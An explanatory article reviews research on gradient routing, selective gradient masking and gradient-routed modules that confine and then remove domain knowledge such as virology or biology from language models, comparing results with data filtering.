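Training repeats two steps. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. In the backward pass, the training program works back from the error to calculate a gradient for each weight, which determines how that weight changes. Gradient routing leaves the prediction alone and blocks some of the gradients, depending on the text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by replacing a layer's activations $a$ with

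$$m \otimes a + (1-m) \otimes \text{stop}(a)$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but passes no gradient back. The two parts always add up to $a$, so the output doesn't change. Where the mask $m$ is 1, the model learns as usual. Where it is 0, the weights that produce the activation learn nothing through it.

In one test, the team trained a model with 303 million parameters and masked the gradients whenever the next token was "California", so that only one coordinate of the residual stream could pass gradients back in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the team had not routed there.

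The team then routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Removing these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and 1.94 on ordinary web text, because the model had come to rely on them for all kinds of text. Biology was affected more than web text only after some further training, when the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. Ignoring the 20 routed tokens hardly changed the biology result (0.17), so the effect went beyond those words.

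### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, called selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In each of the 16 layers of their main model, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for the domain. The reserved weights are the input and output weights of those neurons and the weights of that head. All other weights, including the vectors that represent the tokens, are general. The training program treats three kinds of text differently.

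| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the domain | Normal | Gradients of general weights set to zero | Reserved only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | All |
| Labelled as other text | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | General only |

After training, the researchers set all the reserved weights to zero. The third kind of text prepares the model for this by training the general weights to work without the reserved ones.

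The older method blocks the gradients of activations, whereas this one blocks the gradients of weights. To see why that matters, let $\delta$ be the gradient at a feed-forward layer's output. For a neuron with activation $s_i$ and output vector $d_i$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = d_i \cdot \delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = s_i\,\delta$$

Cloud's team set the first of these gradients to zero for general neurons, so text from the domain could not change those neurons' input weights. They left the second unchanged, so the text could still change the output weights. In terms of the key-value memory, this protected the general neurons' keys but not their values. Blocking the first gradient also cuts off part of the signal to earlier layers, which distorts what the reserved neurons there learn. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate every gradient normally, then discard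 those of the general weights.

### Expressing loss as compute

A rise in loss is hard to interpret because each further reduction costs more training than the last. Going from 3 to 2 takes far more computation than going from 10 to 9. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, therefore use a *compute ratio*, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. They fit a curve to the ordinary model's loss on a domain after $s$ training steps:

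$$L(s) = A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Inverting the curve gives the number of steps after which the ordinary model would have reached a given loss. The compute ratio is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of the model tested})}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the ordinary model})}$$

Suppose that $A = 20$, $s_0 = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, and that the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss on virology is $20/10 = 2$. Another model has a loss of 2.5 with its virology neurons off. The ordinary model reached that loss after $(20/2.5)^4 = 4{,}096$ steps, so the compute ratio is 0.41. With the virology neurons on, the other model's loss is 2.02, which the ordinary model reached after about 9,610 steps, so the ratio is 0.96.

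Much of an ordinary model's early progress on virology papers comes from learning English, which a model can do without training on any virology. A ratio of 0.41 therefore doesn't mean that the model still has 41 per cent of its knowledge of virology.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own classifier labelled each article with one topic, and biology articles contained 3.7 per cent of the tokens. The team compared masking with two filters. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict one also left out articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and the environment. They report results as the percentage of compute lost, shown in the table as compute ratios. Their curve comes from ordinary models of four sizes instead of a single training run, so their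 figures are not directly comparable with those of Roland's team.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Masking, after removal | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

Masking removed the most biology and preserved more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. The team calls masking's trade-off better because, at any given loss on general knowledge, masking produced a higher loss on biology than either filter. Masking also worsened performance on general knowledge, which the paper equates to losing 5 per cent of the compute in one part and 6 per cent in another. The filtered models score above 1 because they used the same total compute to train on less biology and more of everything else.

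The phrase "better trade-off" overstates masking's advantage. The weak filter reduced biology to 0.05 and left related subjects almost intact, while masking lost the equivalent of more than a third of the model's compute on those subjects. A developer would accept that loss only if removing the last few hundredths of biology mattered a great deal. The team argues that larger models learn more from the few texts that escape a filter, so this removal could matter more for them.

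Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities, and it became more effective as models grew. Shilov's team filtered only whole articles, so its results don't show whether masking would outperform token-level filtering.

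The most important result on storage is in an appendix. The model's compute ratio on biology was only 0.15 even before the researchers removed the reserved weights. Those weights had learned little biology, so removing them took away little. In this version, masking mostly prevented the model from learning biology, much as a filter does.

A looser version of this training gives better evidence. The team reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles change the token vectors and all the output weights of the feed-forward layers. The compute ratio on biology was 0.70 before the team removed the reserved weights and 0.12 afterwards, so the model had learned a good deal of biology and lost most of it with those weights. Before the removal, the model predicted other text about as well as an ordinary one.

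### Text that nobody labelled

Cloud and colleagues found that the general neurons learn less biology from an unlabelled biology article than one would expect, given that the article can change every weight. They call this effect *absorption*. Once labelled text has taught the reserved neurons to recognise a domain, those neurons also respond to unlabelled text from it. They reduce the error on that text, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn.

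Suppose predicting a biological term requires adding 10 to its score, and the reserved neurons already add 9. On an unlabelled article, the remaining error is then only 1. If the general neurons correct half of that, they learn to add 0.5, so removing the reserved neurons leaves the model with only 0.5 of the 10 it needs. If the labelled articles are filtered out of training instead, the model learns the term only from the unlabelled ones, and enough of them would teach the general neurons to add the full 10.

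Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets through in small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to remove. They treated part of the Spanish text as unlabelled and defined

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model saw}}$$

In one run, the masked model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After removal, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of the second number to the first, here 0.007. For a filter, it is 1 by definition. In the largest masked model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

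Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, even though the reserved neurons became a smaller share of each layer. But the larger models also trained on more text, including more labelled Spanish, so size may not be the only cause. The researchers also left out a correction they used elsewhere to keep the removal of neurons from inflating the loss. Some of the lost Spanish may therefore have been easy to recover, in which case the true leakage is higher.

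To observe absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues calculated a trained model's gradients on new stories without masking, and divided the size of each gradient by the size of the corresponding weights. Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the general ones, so unlabelled text from the domain mostly updated the reserved weights even without masking. However, the general weights received only slightly larger gradients from English than from Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients, which they did not measure, matters as well as their size.

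Spanish is also an easy case because it has many tokens that English lacks, and ordinary models already develop separate neurons for different languages. The Wikipedia experiment is a harder test, but the team couldn't calculate leakage for it because nobody knows how much biology the other articles contain.

The same approach can work for individual documents. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a model with dedicated neurons for memorising stories that appear many times in its training data. Removing those neurons greatly increased the loss on the repeated stories, while the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model did. Some memorisation remained, since the loss on the repeated stories rose to only about two-thirds of its level in a model that had not memorised them.

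### Separate modules for four fields

Roland and colleagues call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Next to each ordinary feed-forward layer, which they call the core, they place a small feed-forward module for each domain. The outputs add up:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. A feed-forward layer's output is already a sum over its neurons, so a module is simply a block of extra neurons with a switch. The label of the text determines which module is on during training, whereas a mixture-of-experts model learns its own routing.

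During training, virology text activates the core and the virology module. It always updates the module's weights, but it updates the core's weights only with a probability that the team chooses. General text always updates the core, and it sometimes also passes through a randomly chosen module so that the core learns to work with or without one.

The main model had 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module had 640 neurons per layer, compared with 6,400 in the core. The training data consisted of 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million for each domain. The general text included scientific papers prepared in the same way as the specialised ones, so that a module couldn't reduce the loss just by learning the format of a paper.

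The model had a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology with its virology module on. Switching the module off lowered the ratio to about that of a model trained on data with virology filtered out, but didn't change performance on general text. In sentences the team picked as examples, switching off a module raised the loss mainly on specialist terms such as "scission" and hardly at all on ordinary words. The match with the filtered model suggests that the module absorbed most of the knowledge specific to virology, even though half of the virology batches had also updated the core.

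The modules also worked in combination, although the team had never trained the model with all of them on. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each combination.

The researchers also achieved this separation without GRAM by training a model on general text alone, freezing it, and then training a small set of extra weights for each field. With complete labels, this method did about as well as GRAM, but it did worse when several sets of extra weights were active at once. It also depended more on the labels. When the team removed half of the training labels for a 400-million-parameter model, the average compute ratio on the removed fields was 0.60 with GRAM, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the frozen model. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

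### Results from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The team repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, keeping only virology and removing the other three fields. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed fields fell, while the ratio on general text stayed close to 1. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. Roland and colleagues suggest that leaving out a field has little effect on small models because they mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while it affects larger models more because they learn more that is specific to the field.

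The 5-billion-parameter model departed from the trend by doing unusually well on virology, but its size was probably not the reason. In the smaller models, an error in the training program mixed gradients from general text into the modules' updates, which weakened them. To compensate, the team showed those models the specialised text three or four times as often. The team fixed the error for the largest model but kept the extra repetition. In a single test with 200 million parameters, the fix alone raised the ratio on retained fields from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio on removed fields. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

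### How well the removal lasts

Some methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, but the knowledge often returns quickly with further training, which suggests that most of it was still in the weights. If a model stored its knowledge of a domain only in the weights reserved for it, then after those weights were removed, the model should relearn the domain about as slowly as one never trained on it.

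The results broadly agree with this. After masking, the Wikipedia model needed seven times as much further training text to regain its biology knowledge as it did after a method applied to the finished model. It needed as much text as after strict filtering and slightly more than after weak filtering. After adjusting for the masked model's poorer general knowledge, the team found it about as resistant to relearning biology as the weakly filtered model.

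Roland's team found the same pattern in a small model trained on children's stories, with modules for topics such as alien encounters. Further training raised the compute ratio on removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering. The ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost complete recovery, with a method applied to the finished model.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that filtering had more effect on larger protein models, but its effect did not last through further training. A method that lasts as well as filtering may therefore not be enough for safety. Filtering is still the right comparison for evidence about storage, because a filtered model has never had the knowledge.

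### What this means for ordinary models

These experiments show that training can confine much of what a transformer learns about a field specifically to a small group of neurons chosen in advance, but not that ordinary training produces such a group. In ordinary training, any token can change any weight, and there is no obvious reason for knowledge of biology to end up in one place. The teams needed labels to create this separation, which searches of ordinary models have not found for school subjects.

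The GRAM experiments on the children's stories varied how often text on a module's topic could also change the core, which gives some idea of what happens with less steering. The table shows the compute ratios at the two extremes.

| How often topic text changes the core | General stories | Topic, module on | Topic, module off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

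When topic text could always change the core, the model became better at everything, but switching off the module removed much less of its knowledge of the topic. The core scored 0.89, compared with 0.78 for a filtered model that had never seen the topic, so the core had probably learned something about the topic too. Training used the shared neurons as well as the dedicated ones, which improved the model's text prediction. Keeping a domain separate therefore makes prediction worse, so ordinary training doesn't favour it.

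An older, more extreme design called DEMix gives every domain its own feed-forward block and has no shared one. In the same experiment, its compute ratio was only 0.18 on the retained topics, because each block had to learn basic English from a small amount of text. Much of what a model needs to write about a topic is common to all topics, so a module for one field needs the core for the rest.

Absorption suggests how some separation could arise without labels. If a few neurons happened to specialise in a domain early in training, they would reduce the error on later texts from that domain, so other neurons would learn less from those texts. None of these teams tested this in a model trained entirely without labels. They also didn't use their models to check the search methods described earlier. A model whose biology neurons are known in advance would be a good test of whether ranking neurons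 by activity or attribution finds the right ones.

### Size, labels and shared knowledge

The largest of these models has 5 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the Wikipedia model. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in both studies, has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models or tested it at the scale of the most capable ones. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation. Both teams measured how well the models predict text, which doesn't directly show whether the models can still answer questions or carry out tasks in the removed field.

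Absorption reduces the need for labels, but someone still has to choose the domains before training and label enough text for the reserved neurons to specialise. These methods would not help a developer who later wanted to remove a domain that had no neurons of its own.

Knowledge shared between fields is a more basic problem. In the Wikipedia model, removing biology also damaged knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Even the weak filter, which left every article on those subjects in the training data, damaged it slightly. Some of that damage is unavoidable, because a model without knowledge of cells will be worse at predicting text about cancer. Labels can determine which weights an article changes, but they can't separate knowledge that belongs to both fields. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate fields that overlap substantially.
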